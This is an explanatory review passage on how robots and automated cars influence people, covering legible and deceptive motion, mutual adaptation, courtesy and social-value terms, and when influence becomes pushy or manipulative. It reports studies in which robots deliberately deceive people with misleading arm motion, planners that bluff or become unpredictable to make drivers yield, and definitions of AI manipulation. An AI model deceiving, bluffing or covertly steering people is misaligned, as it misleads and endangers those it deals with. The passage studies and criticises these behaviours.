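Dragan and colleagues then had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before a robot arm reached it. After two rounds of direct motion, the arm moved as if it were going for the other bottle. Participants trusted the robot significantly less afterwards and rated it a better opponent. Seven thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. People may therefore fail to recognise deceptive motion even after it has misled them.

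Deceptive motion is easier to detect when a robot repeats it. In another online study, with 51 people, the exaggerated path deceived everyone in the first of six rounds but was much less effective by the last. If a robot with two possible goals always signals the wrong one, people can infer its real goal. Mixing deceptive and truthful motion at random worked better, so a robot in a contest can benefit from being hard to predict.

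### Whether legibility leaves people freer

Legible motion influences people even when it is truthful, because the robot chooses it for its effect on their beliefs, and they act on those beliefs. Unlike blocking a lane, which changes what drivers can do, a truthful signal leaves people's options mostly unchanged and helps them choose.

In the merge game, suppose the robot goes half the time and the driver can't tell when. The driver's average payoff is −3.5 for going and 0.5 for waiting, so the driver always waits. If the robot shows early what it will do, the driver can wait when it goes and go when it waits, which raises the average payoff from 0.5 to 2.

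This assumes that signalling doesn't change how often the robot goes. Since the driver does better by waiting whenever the chance of the robot going is above about 21%, even a fairly weak signal can get the robot the gap. A robot that maximises its own payoff would then signal that it was going every time, and the driver's payoff would always be 1. Its motion would be perfectly legible and truthful, but the robot would have used the signal to become the leader. A robot that edged forward while planning to pull back if challenged could get the same result by bluffing, so shaping beliefs can raise questions of manipulation as well as honesty.

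Whether legible motion leaves people freer therefore depends partly on who makes the choice it signals. The adaptive hallway robot left free the side the person was likely to take, then signalled that it would take the other, while the fixed-side robot signalled a side chosen before they met. Participants found the adaptive robot more competent and less uncomfortable to be around.

A motion that makes a robot's goal clear to one person can inconvenience another. Dragan and Srinivasa show that a legible trajectory may pass much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because the planner reduces clearance to make the goal clearer. In a corridor, that obstacle could be someone standing against the wall.

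## What happens once people learn how the robot behaves?

Deceptive motion works less well each time a robot repeats it, because people learn what to expect. Planners that rely on people's ordinary reactions have the same problem. Most predict people's responses with a fixed rule, so if a driver brakes for a merging robot car today, the planner predicts that the driver will brake tomorrow too. But someone who meets the same kind of robot car on every commute can find out what it does when they don't brake.

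Once people learn how a robot behaves, they may stop giving way to one that pushes in, or start pushing past one that always waits. An experiment in which each person meets the robot only once or twice can miss both effects.

### Estimating whether a person will switch

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) models a robot and a person who must do a task the same way but disagree about how. In its main example, the two carry a table through a door. The robot should face the door because its sensor points forwards, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer the robot to face the other way. The table turns only when both rotate it in the same direction.

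At each step, the person either keeps to their own way or switches to the robot's. The probability of switching, α, is their adaptability. Someone with α = 0 never switches, and someone with α = 1 switches at once. The robot starts with an equal belief in five values of α and updates it with Bayes' rule:

new belief in α ∝ old belief × α, if the person switches

new belief in α ∝ old belief × (1 − α), if the person doesn't

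The table below works through two refusals, leaving out the model's small chance of random actions. It starts just after the first disagreement. The robot learns nothing from that disagreement because the person hadn't yet seen what the robot would do.

| Adaptability | At the start | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 13% |
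| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Chance of switching next** | 50% | 25% | 17% |

The robot then weighs the benefit of getting its own way against the time lost in disagreement. Suppose finishing the robot's way is worth 10, finishing the person's way is worth 8, and each further step of disagreement reduces either value by 10%. At the start, insisting for one more step is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8) = 8.1, slightly more than the 8 for giving in. After one refusal, it is worth 0.9 × (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8) = 7.65, so the robot should give in.

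The full planner makes this comparison over the rest of the task. It solves a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a planning problem in which the robot can see part of the situation, such as the table's angle, but must infer the rest, here α.

The robot also needs to remember more than one step. In a pilot by Nikolaidis and colleagues with 30 people, the robot considered only the previous step, and in 23% of cases it and the person kept switching to each other's way of doing the task, as in the reciprocal dance. When a person went back to their original way, the robot had just tried that way itself, so it mistook a stubborn person for an adaptable one. In the main study, the robot considered the last three steps.

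### The table-carrying study

Sixty-nine people took part in the study online. They clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of HERB, the two-armed robot from the legibility experiments. The table started slightly turned towards the worse position to encourage people to prefer it, and the researchers excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's position.

One group worked with the adaptive robot and another with a robot that never gave in. A third group worked with a robot that learned their preference through cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles.

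With the adaptive robot, 57% of people ended up doing the task the robot's way, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone did so with the robot that never gave in, because they couldn't finish otherwise. Participants rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that never gave in, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and their satisfaction didn't differ significantly. Trust in the adaptive robot was also at most half a point lower than trust in the cross-trained robot on a five-point scale, according to a non-inferiority test.

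*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of this research, reports that mutual adaptation also improved team performance in social navigation and in shared control of a robot, and that people rated a robot that adapted this way about as trustworthy as one that only adapted to them.

In the table study, performance was measured by how many people finished in the position the researchers had defined as better. The robot's preference for that position was based on something the person didn't know, so leading them there is easy to defend. The merge game has no outcome that is best for both sides, so a robot using the same model would lead drivers towards whatever outcome suited the robot.

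### Learning to hold out

The model treats adaptability as a fixed trait, but when a robot gives in, people learn that it will do so. Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people do the task in two parts and reset the robot's estimate of their adaptability in between. They expected that people who had got their own way in the first part would trust the robot more and follow it in the second. Trust did rise, but only 13% of these people switched to following the robot. They had also become more confident that they could complete the task.

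In another study, 58 people did the table task and then met the robot in a simulated hallway, where both tried to take the same side. Of those who hadn't switched in the table task, 79% also held their side in the hallway, compared with 50% of those who had switched. One participant wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

Some of this is probably temperament, since a person who is stubborn in the first task is likely to be stubborn in the second. Behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second. The comments are better evidence of learning, because people described what they had concluded about the robot.

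People who know how the robot behaves can exploit its planner. In the worked example, a person gets their way by refusing once, so anyone who understands the robot has a reason to refuse, even if they are willing to adapt. The robot would then mistake their knowledge of its policy for low adaptability.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models how people's expectations of a robot's capabilities change over time. The robot chooses between revealing what it can do and taking the best action given what the person already knows. In an experiment, teams did significantly better with this robot than with robots that assumed people would adapt completely.

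### Influence that wears off

Drivers can also learn to resist a robot. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested the one-off Stackelberg planner over 36 simulated encounters per person, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The robot car earned reward for slowing the participant down without a collision. Participants scored points for making progress, staying on the road and not crashing.

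Forty-five people watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. They passed the robot significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first on the highway and at the intersection. Their choices did not change significantly at the roundabout, but they had rarely yielded there to begin with.

Ten other people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. In all three settings, they got significantly further in the last encounter than in the first. They had practised without the robot until they reached expert scores, so better driving probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A comparison group driving the same number of rounds beside a car that wasn't programmed to slow them down would have made this clearer.

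### Making the robot harder to predict

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy was to make the robot less predictable. In the version they tested with people, the robot maximises

its own reward + a weight × the person's uncertainty about whether the robot wants to avoid a collision

The second term has the opposite purpose to legible motion. It works because even a small risk of a crash makes people wait. Suppose the robot in the merge game goes in one encounter out of four and the driver can't tell which. Going is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 10 = −0.25 to the driver, and waiting is worth 0.25, so the driver should always wait.

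Winning the right of way like this doesn't necessarily benefit the robot. Because three out of four encounters end in a stand-off, it averages 0.75, less than the 1 it would get by always letting the driver go first. To do better than that, it would have to go more than a third of the time.

The researchers tested the idea with 11 people who walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone flew across their path. Each person met two versions of the drone 25 times. The Stackelberg version always backed off once the person came within a certain distance. The unpredictable version chose at random between a longer and a shorter distance for backing off, and it spent significantly less time in reverse.

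It isn't clear that unpredictability caused the difference. A drone that sometimes backs off only at a shorter distance is also bolder, and the study didn't include a consistently bold drone for comparison. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the Stackelberg drone, but the increase in its reversing time wasn't significant (p = 0.09). The main test also uses 328 paired observations, but 11 people making 25 crossings with each drone would provide only 275.

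### Planning for a person who changes

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* puts the learning into the robot's model of the person. The model has two hidden parts. One, *z*, is the person's present strategy, such as driving defensively. The other, φ, is the rule by which they change strategy, such as "slow down if the robot merges". With *x* as the traffic situation, they develop as follows:

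*h* = π(*x*, *z*)

next *z* = *g*(*x*, *r*, *h*, *z*, φ)

next φ = *G*(*x*, *r*, *h*, φ)

The first line gives the person's action, the second gives their immediate reaction to the robot, and the third gives how repeated encounters change the way they react. For example, if the robot keeps cutting in, φ may change from "slow down" to "speed up and pass". A planner with a fixed response rule leaves out the third line. The robot can't observe *z* or φ, so it keeps a belief about both and solves another MOMDP approximately by sampling possible futures.

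The researchers first tested the method on a simulated driver who switched from follower to leader after the robot had cut in during more than three of the last six encounters, and switched back after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed this driver more than the Stackelberg planner did and had fewer collisions. It had a considerable advantage because its model of φ contained exactly these two roles.

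They then recruited 20 people, with an average age of about 24, to drive a simulated car with a wheel and pedals. Each person encountered each of three planners 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 encounters. Two of the planners were the Stackelberg planner and a version of it with random noise added to its actions. The robot's objective was again to slow the driver down.

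In both settings, drivers made significantly less progress with the new planner than with either of the others. The new planner had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy version on the highway. The paper reports F statistics but no standardised effect sizes, so the percentages below are calculated from the F statistics. They estimate how much of the variation came from the choice of planner, after setting aside differences between drivers.

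| Measure | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's progress | F = 97.7 (14%) | F = 25.9 (4%) |
| Robot's reward | F = 21.0 (3%) | F = 19.8 (3%) |
| Collisions | F = 8.6 (1%) | F = 75.2 (11%) |

Most of these effects are small. The tests also treat the 600 encounters with each planner as if each involved a different driver, but there were only 20 drivers, so the results look more certain than they are. The tests compare averages over all 30 encounters, so they don't directly test whether the new planner's influence faded more slowly.

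Participants found the new planner harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. Its reward didn't include unpredictability, so the robot became hard to predict only because that helped it slow people down. This result is weak but independent support for the idea behind the drone study. The paper also reports the drone study under a different name.

### A robot that always waits

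A cautious robot has the opposite problem. In the merge game, a driver who knows the robot will wait always goes. Learning this needn't take long. Suppose a driver estimates the chance that the robot will go as

(times it went + 1) / (encounters so far + 2)

The estimate starts at 50%, so the driver waits. If the robot also waits each time, the estimate falls to 33%, then 25%, then 20%. Going is the better choice once the estimate is below about 21%, so the driver goes from the fourth encounter on.

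*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this reasoning to crosswalks, treating crossing the road as a game of chicken, like the merge game. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball writes that pedestrians on most streets today always yield to cars. According to The Register's (2016) summary of his explanation, there is always some chance that a human driver will do something unexpected. Automated cars would be risk-averse, so pedestrians who knew this could "behave with impunity".

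He thinks streets could become friendlier to people on foot, but UC Santa Cruz reports his conclusion that slower journeys in city traffic could hold back the adoption of automated cars. In *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, Hulse similarly calls cars that always yield impractical, even though pedestrians would probably be safer. A pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing because the car will stop may only be using a right of way that drivers had been ignoring, so "exploitation" is the wrong word for many of these cases.

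The argument depends on pedestrians being very sure that the car will stop. They have far more to lose than the driver in the merge game. If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting a few seconds, stepping out makes sense only when the chance that the car won't stop is below one in a million. Even a perfectly cautious car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 11.25 metres to stop, if it takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

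Pedestrians also have to know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Millard-Ball's paper raises this problem. While automated and human-driven cars share the road, people who can't tell them apart may wait to make sure a car has seen them.

### Whether people take advantage

The hallway study with HERB is the most direct evidence here that people learn to exploit a robot that gives in. It also suggests that not everyone does, because about a fifth of the people who had seen HERB give in still moved aside for it in the next task. But the penalty for a wrong guess in that study was only a few clicks, so it can't show how participants would behave in front of a moving car.

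Studies with cars give less direct evidence. *External Human Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* tested external displays on automated cars in a pedestrian simulator. Displays that announced in advance what the car would do led people to start crossing earlier, and the paper warns that people may come to rely on the display and pay too little attention to the car's motion. This fits Millard-Ball's claim that people will act on what they learn about automated cars. However, these pedestrians were responding to a signal, while the argument about impunity concerns people who step out without one.

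Anecdotal reports from Rochester, Minnesota, describe drivers aggressively following a slow automated shuttle and overtaking it at crosswalks. Drivers also overtake slow vehicles driven by people, so these reports don't show that people were taking advantage of automation. But they suggest that a cautious vehicle can endanger pedestrians by making the drivers behind it impatient.

Testing the claim requires studies that follow the same people for a long time. Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth, in *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, point out that researchers had done little work on long-term effects. They brought 21 people to a controlled outdoor site for three sessions, far less exposure than a person living on a robotaxi route would get. What residents learn may also go out of date, since a company can change how assertively its cars drive.

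### Carrying habits over to other people

A driver who gets used to cutting in front of robots might start doing it to people. *A Unified Framework* raises the related worry that people could drive more aggressively if cars repeatedly merge in front of them. None of the experiments described here tested how participants treated other people afterwards. In the hallway study, habits carried over from one task to another, but the robot stayed the same.

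Whether habits spread probably depends on whether drivers can tell robots from people. Suppose robot cars in the merge game always wait and human drivers go half the time. Once robots make up more than 4/7 of traffic (about 57%), a driver who can't tell them apart does best by always going. That driver then crashes in half of their encounters with people, who still go half the time.

A driver who can recognise robot cars can go ahead of them while still negotiating with everyone else. Clearly marking automated cars could therefore limit how much this behaviour spills over to human drivers, but it would also make the automated cars easier to exploit. Researchers could test both effects by having people drive among marked or unmarked robot cars for several weeks, then measuring the gaps they accept in front of human drivers.

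## How can a planner count the inconvenience it causes?

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observed that the better a robot can predict how people will react to it, the more its treatment of them depends on what its objective rewards. Cars that forecast people's motion and kept out of the way were cautious even with selfish objectives, but cars that planned around how people would react to them started to cut drivers off and inch forward at intersections to go first. The paper draws this contrast from examples of earlier planners and doesn't measure how common the aggressive behaviour was.

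### The courtesy term

The paper's remedy is a courtesy term, a cost charged to the robot for making a person worse off than in a chosen comparison case. The robot still treats the driver as giving a best response, but it now minimises

its own cost + λ × max(0, person's cost − person's best cost in the comparison case)

The weight λ sets how much the person's inconvenience matters, and setting λ = 0 gives the earlier selfish robot. The objective penalizes the robot for making the person worse off than in the comparison case but doesn't reward it for making them better off. The paper bases this on prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. That supports giving gains less weight, but not ignoring them.

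The paper tries three comparison cases:

- The robot is absent, and the person does whatever suits them best.
- The robot is fully helpful and acts only to lower the person's cost, for instance by braking to let them change lanes.
- The robot continues as before, for instance at the same speed, and the person does the best they can around it.

The third case, in which the robot continues at its speed, allows for the needs of the robot's passenger. Suppose a person wants to turn right at a junction while a robot drives straight towards it from their left. In the first two cases, where the robot is absent or fully helpful, the person would turn at once, so making them wait counts as an inconvenience. When judged against those cases in simulation, the courteous robot slowed down and let the person go. In the third case, the person would have had to slow down anyway, so the robot added no inconvenience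 by going first, and it did.

In the merge game, inconvenience is how far the driver's payoff falls below their best payoff in the comparison case. A driver who yields gets 1.

| Comparison case | Driver's best payoff | Inconvenience if the robot goes | Robot goes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 3 | 2 | λ is below 1 |
| Robot fully helpful | 3 | 2 | λ is below 1 |
| Robot already committed to going | 1 | 0 | always |

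In the first two rows, going is worth 3 − 2λ to the robot and waiting is worth 1. In the last row, λ makes no difference, however large it is, because the robot multiplies it by zero.

These results assume that the driver always yields when the robot goes. If the driver yields only 90% of the time, going is worth 1.7 to the robot before the courtesy penalty. The driver's average loss, compared with having no robot there, rises from 2 to 3.1 because it now includes the risk of a crash. The robot then goes only if λ is below about 0.23.

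Under the third comparison case, a robot that replans many times a second could avoid most of the penalty for inconveniencing the driver by merging slowly. Each new plan compares the robot's next move with its own latest action. Once the robot has started to drift into the gap, continuing to drift becomes the baseline, and the driver's best payoff under that baseline is lower.

If the comparison case is a fully helpful robot, the person can never do better than in that case. The robot therefore subtracts the same number from the person's cost for every plan, and it makes the same choice as if it had added λ times the person's whole cost to its own. The paper rejects that simpler objective as possibly too conservative, but this version of the courtesy term is equally conservative. The comparison case affects the decision only when the robot could leave the person better off than in that case.

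In one simulation, a robot was stuck behind an obstruction and needed to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. Another car was waiting behind the robot. With the fully helpful comparison and a high λ, the robot backed up to block the car behind it until the human driver had passed. According to the paper, this may not be practical on a real road.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) also compares what happens with what the person would have done without the robot. It counts changes in the person's effort and in the goals they achieve, so a robot can get credit for helping. Giving this credit suits a household robot, but a driver who has been cut off may not care that the robot helped someone earlier.

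### Simulated and recorded lane changes

The other simulations used cars and roads at one-tenth scale. When both cars started at 0.85 metres per second, a selfish robot merged just in front of the driver, who had to brake. As λ rose, the robot left a larger gap, until the driver could keep their speed. When both started at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous robot merged behind the driver instead. The simulated driver had exactly the cost function that the robot assumed, so these results show how the term changes a plan but not whether real drivers would feel less inconvenienced. The robot also looked only one second ahead, so it did not count any later delay.

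The paper then tested whether people are courteous in this sense, using 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. It applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 of them, once with only selfish features such as speed, comfort and distance from other cars, and once with the courtesy term added. On the remaining 53, the model with the courtesy term produced trajectories that were significantly closer to what people did and left more space for the driver behind than those of the selfish model.

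Testing on separate data makes it unlikely that the improvement came only from fitting an extra feature. But leaving space also protects the merging driver from being hit from behind. If the selfish model's distance feature represented that risk poorly, the courtesy term could have made up for it. The test is therefore better evidence that the term helps predict lane changes than that drivers are motivated by consideration for others.

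It also doesn't determine what λ should be. Fitting λ to recordings gives the average driver's courtesy, and the paper suggests that automated cars could be more courteous than that.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write it as an angle φ, which gives driver 1 the utility

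cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other's reward

A driver with an angle of 0° is egoistic, one with 45° is prosocial and one with 90° is altruistic. At −45°, the driver is competitive and wants to do better than the other driver.

For positive angles below 90°, dividing the SVO formula by cos(φ) gives the other driver's reward a weight of tan(φ) relative to the robot's own. In the merge game, a robot therefore prefers to go first if its angle is below 45°, which corresponds to λ = 1. The altruism weights in the earlier lane-change study measure the same trade-off on a different scale, and augmented altruism adds the other side's altruism. SVO doesn't compare outcomes with a reference case, so it counts gains to the other driver as well as losses.

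The robot estimates another driver's angle by predicting how the driver would move with each of several angles, then favouring the angles whose predictions are closest to the driver's actual motion. It uses these estimates to find a Nash equilibrium between the cars. Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded highway merges, against a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

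| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with each driver's best fixed angle | 0.82 |
| Game with angles updated during the merge | 0.75 |

The reported 25% improvement includes about 5% from modelling the interaction at all. Compared with the egoistic game, updating the angles reduced the error by about 20%.

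The estimates may reflect a driver's situation as much as the driver's preferences. In one merge, the second driver looked egoistic while keeping the gap closed, looked more prosocial when dropping back, and looked egoistic again a few seconds later. *SocialTraj* (2025), which uses an angle for each vehicle to predict its path, assumes that these preferences stay consistent over short periods. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. But a driver running out of slip road has more to lose by waiting. If the learned rewards don't include that, urgency will appear as competitiveness in the estimate.

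A single angle also can't represent how much a driver cares about either outcome. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out that it can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anybody's safety, including their own. In the merge game, a perfectly competitive driver, at −45°, would rather crash than let the other driver go first, because a crash worth −10 to each side has a utility of zero, while letting the other driver go first has a negative utility.

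The robot also needs an angle of its own, which it can't get just by estimating other people's. Schwarting and colleagues leave this choice to the designer, and suggest that a robot might become more competitive when merging. Making every robot highly altruistic could bring back the stand-off in which both sides wait. To handle this case, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) instructs an AI agent at a simulated crossing that the two sides' angles should add up to about 90°, and that it should go if both sides are too accommodating.

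### Measuring changes in behaviour

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, measure how much the robot changes what the other driver is likely to do. Write P₀(*h*) for the probability of action *h* in the robot's absence and P(*h* | *r*) for its probability given the robot's plan. The courtesy reward is

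exp(−Σ P₀(*h*) log[P₀(*h*) / P(*h* | *r*)])

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose a driver would keep their speed 90% of the time if the robot weren't there. A merge with a large gap lowers that probability to 80% and earns a courtesy reward of 0.96, while a merge that lowers it to 20% earns 0.32.

This measure counts every change in a driver's behaviour as discourteous, including a welcome one. If the robot holds back another car so that a waiting driver can turn, the robot's score falls. The measure also counts a driver as undisturbed if they carry on despite a frighteningly close pass. The method still depends on knowing what drivers want, because it calculates both distributions from an assumed reward.

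In a simulated roundabout, a robot optimized only for courtesy averaged 10.3 metres from the other car, compared with 8.7 metres for a selfish one. With the courteous robot, one of the two cars also reached the crossing point sooner, after 4.4 seconds instead of 4.6. When the courteous robot was already ahead, it sped up to clear the way instead of waiting.

Wang and colleagues then analysed 219 recorded pairs of cars at three roundabouts. Courtesy was the dominant motive of entering drivers 49% of the time at an American roundabout with stop signs, 31% at an American one with yield signs, and 14% at a German one with the same rules. The stop-sign figure may be partly due to drivers obeying the law, since the method classifies braking for a sign as courtesy. The comparison between countries covers only one roundabout in each, with 25 and 26 pairs of cars, so it is weak evidence of a cultural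 difference.

### When the robot misjudges the stakes

All these methods need an estimate of what matters to the other driver. Inverse reinforcement learning can't fully supply it, because the noisily rational model depends only on the product of β and the reward. A driver with high stakes who chooses erratically therefore looks the same as a consistent driver with low stakes. Suppose yielding lowers a driver's reward by 2, but their β is half what the robot assumes. The robot will estimate the loss as 1 and go first at any λ below 2, when it should do so only below 1.

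Unequal collision penalties can work against the person with more to lose. The 2026 crossing study penalises a collision by 150 points for the pedestrian and 100 for the vehicle, then instructs the pedestrian to yield and allows the vehicle to be more assertive. That may prevent crashes, but it gives priority to the less vulnerable side.

Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, raise similar objections to courtesy and SVO. Other people's objectives are uncertain, combine many concerns, and may not explain their behaviour well. They instead measure how far each agent departs from the motion it wanted in order to keep everyone safe. In a simplified version, the robot's change *a* and the driver's change *b* minimise

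γ₁*a*² + γ₂*b*²

subject to the two changes being enough to prevent a collision. If the cars must change their acceleration by a total of 3 metres per second squared, and γ₂ is twice γ₁, the robot makes a change of 2 and the driver 1. Remy and colleagues learn the likely values of γ from recorded driving. The method still has to assume what motion each driver wanted, and it can't tell that the same braking might be trivial for one driver and painful for another.

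Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, measure how much each agent contributes to resolving a conflict, compared with continuing at its current velocity. If a robot overtakes a simulated walker who has to jump aside, the walker gets 100% of the responsibility for preventing the collision. If the robot goes around the walker, the robot gets 100%. Probst and colleagues note that the first result is unacceptable and the second is fine, because nobody can expect the walker to see a robot coming from behind. Judging who should have avoided the collision therefore requires context that the score doesn't include.

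### Many people, each slightly delayed

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* considers inconvenience to only one driver. If a merge delays that driver and 19 cars behind by half a second each, the robot counts only half a second of the ten-second total delay.

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) measure the total delay each automated car causes everyone else. The cars choose routes through a city instead of planning individual manoeuvres. For each car, the researchers rerun the day's simulated traffic without it and add up the differences in everyone else's travel time. The car's reward is minus its own travel time, minus a weight times this total.

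In simulations of Ingolstadt with 40% automated cars, selfish routing made human drivers' journeys 1.7% longer than before the automated cars arrived. Adding a social reward with a weight of 0.1 reduced this to 1.1%. Automated cars' journeys were 3.74% shorter with selfish routing and 3.79% shorter with the social reward. That difference is far smaller than the variation between the three runs, although Psarou and colleagues describe it as a benefit to the automated cars. Raising the weight to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points and reduced the automated cars' gain by 1.3 points, so traffic as a whole was worse off than with a weight of 0.1.

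*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) likewise derives conditions under which altruistic routing lowers total travel cost, raises it or has no effect once other drivers choose new routes in response.

Adding up delays also hides who bears them. Twenty half-second delays count the same as one ten-second delay, though most people would hardly notice half a second. Removing one car at a time can also miss harm. If two robot cars driving side by side hold up a queue, removing either one leaves the other in the way, so neither is counted as causing the delay.

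A robot can inconvenience people after it has left, for instance by leaving a tool where someone else will have to move it. *Courteous Anticipation* (2026) has robots account for the future effort they leave for others sharing the space. Adding a cleaning robot with this objective reduced the time for the other robots' tasks from 507 to 263 seconds. Those robots had known tasks, so their future effort was much easier to estimate than a person's would be.

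### The robot's own passengers

The robot's own cost includes its passengers' time and safety, so a higher λ means they give up more of both. How much they give up depends heavily on which cars receive the social reward. When Psarou and colleagues gave it only to the 10% of automated cars with the most effect on traffic, those cars' journeys became 0.18% longer than before automation, while the other automated cars' journeys became 4.21% shorter. When the 10% were chosen at random, their journeys became 3.45% shorter and the others' 3.78% shorter.

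Passengers may also have to accept more risk. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a planner that took account of other road users' risk significantly reduced that risk, but the robot car's own risk cost rose by 7% to 9%. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024), people in a representative German survey were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The survey doesn't show how much risk they would accept in a car they had paid for, or on behalf of a child in the back seat.

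An empty car avoids this conflict, and *Courteous Autonomous Cars* suggests using a higher λ when nobody is on board. But other drivers can often see whether a car is empty and could learn to push in front of empty ones.

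## When does influence become pushy or manipulative?

The courtesy term penalizes a robot for the inconvenience it causes, regardless of how it causes it. In the merge game, a driver who could have gone first loses 2 points by yielding, whether the robot is really going or only pretending. Many people would object to both robots, but for different reasons.

A robot's influence is pushy when it works by making refusal burdensome or dangerous, and manipulative when it works by bypassing or misleading a person's judgement. Influence alone can't be the fault, since any robot in a shared space influences people, even a parked one that they have to walk around.

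Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every deliberate use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes a man in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a robot car has to take up part of the road, but that doesn't justify taking the part that makes a driver brake hard.

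### Changing the stakes or changing beliefs

When the robot in the merge game goes, the driver's payoff for refusing to yield drops from 3 to −10. A driver who recognizes this will yield.

Now suppose the robot edges forward but will pull back if the driver keeps going. Going is still worth 3 to the driver, but the robot has made the driver believe it is worth −10, so the driver yields.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the driver would do the same if they knew the robot's whole plan. They would still yield to the committed robot, but they would go if they knew the robot was bluffing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Strudler proposed a similar test. He counts it as manipulation when a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because they are unaware of it, though he doesn't claim that this covers every case of manipulation.

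### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Their 2019 paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of language models, similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them.

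A robot car's influence is rarely hidden in this way. The driver can see the car, and its objective of taking the gap is obvious, but the driver can't tell whether it will pull back. The hidden-influence account therefore fits a bluff only if the robot's planned next move counts as part of the influence.

The main objection to this account is that people call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though all three are quite open. Some philosophers therefore count pressure as manipulation when it falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King give an early example of a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. For Kligman and Culver, pressure becomes coercion when the incentive is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to refuse.

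Others define manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or misplaced attention. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails where it matters most. Nagging is also a problem for this account, because it needn't involve a trick.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle argues that both work by getting someone to make a mistake, either by adopting a faulty belief or by acting against their own better judgement. A driver who brakes to avoid a crash has made no mistake, so on this view the dangerous merge that made them brake isn't manipulative. Reserving "manipulative" for behaviour that misleads people or bypasses their judgement, and calling the rest "pushy", is partly a choice of terms, but it separates faults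 that need different remedies.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four dimensions for judging a system's behaviour:

- **Incentive:** the behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system can be understood as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective.
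- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

A robot can have intent in this sense without human-like thought. The 2016 best-response planner has it because it chooses actions by predicting how the driver will react to them. A predict-then-plan robot lacks this intent, even when it gets in a driver's way.

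Having an incentive to influence people doesn't separate good influence from bad either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system able to influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward depends on what they do. Any interaction-aware planner that gains from people making room fits this description. Whether a merge is acceptable therefore depends mainly on whether the influence is covert or harmful.

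A robot can also bluff without intending to. Suppose a receding-horizon robot plans to complete a merge, starts drifting into a driver's lane, and pulls back when the driver doesn't brake. At each step it follows the best plan it has, and none of those plans includes a bluff, but the driver still faces a threat that the robot won't carry out.

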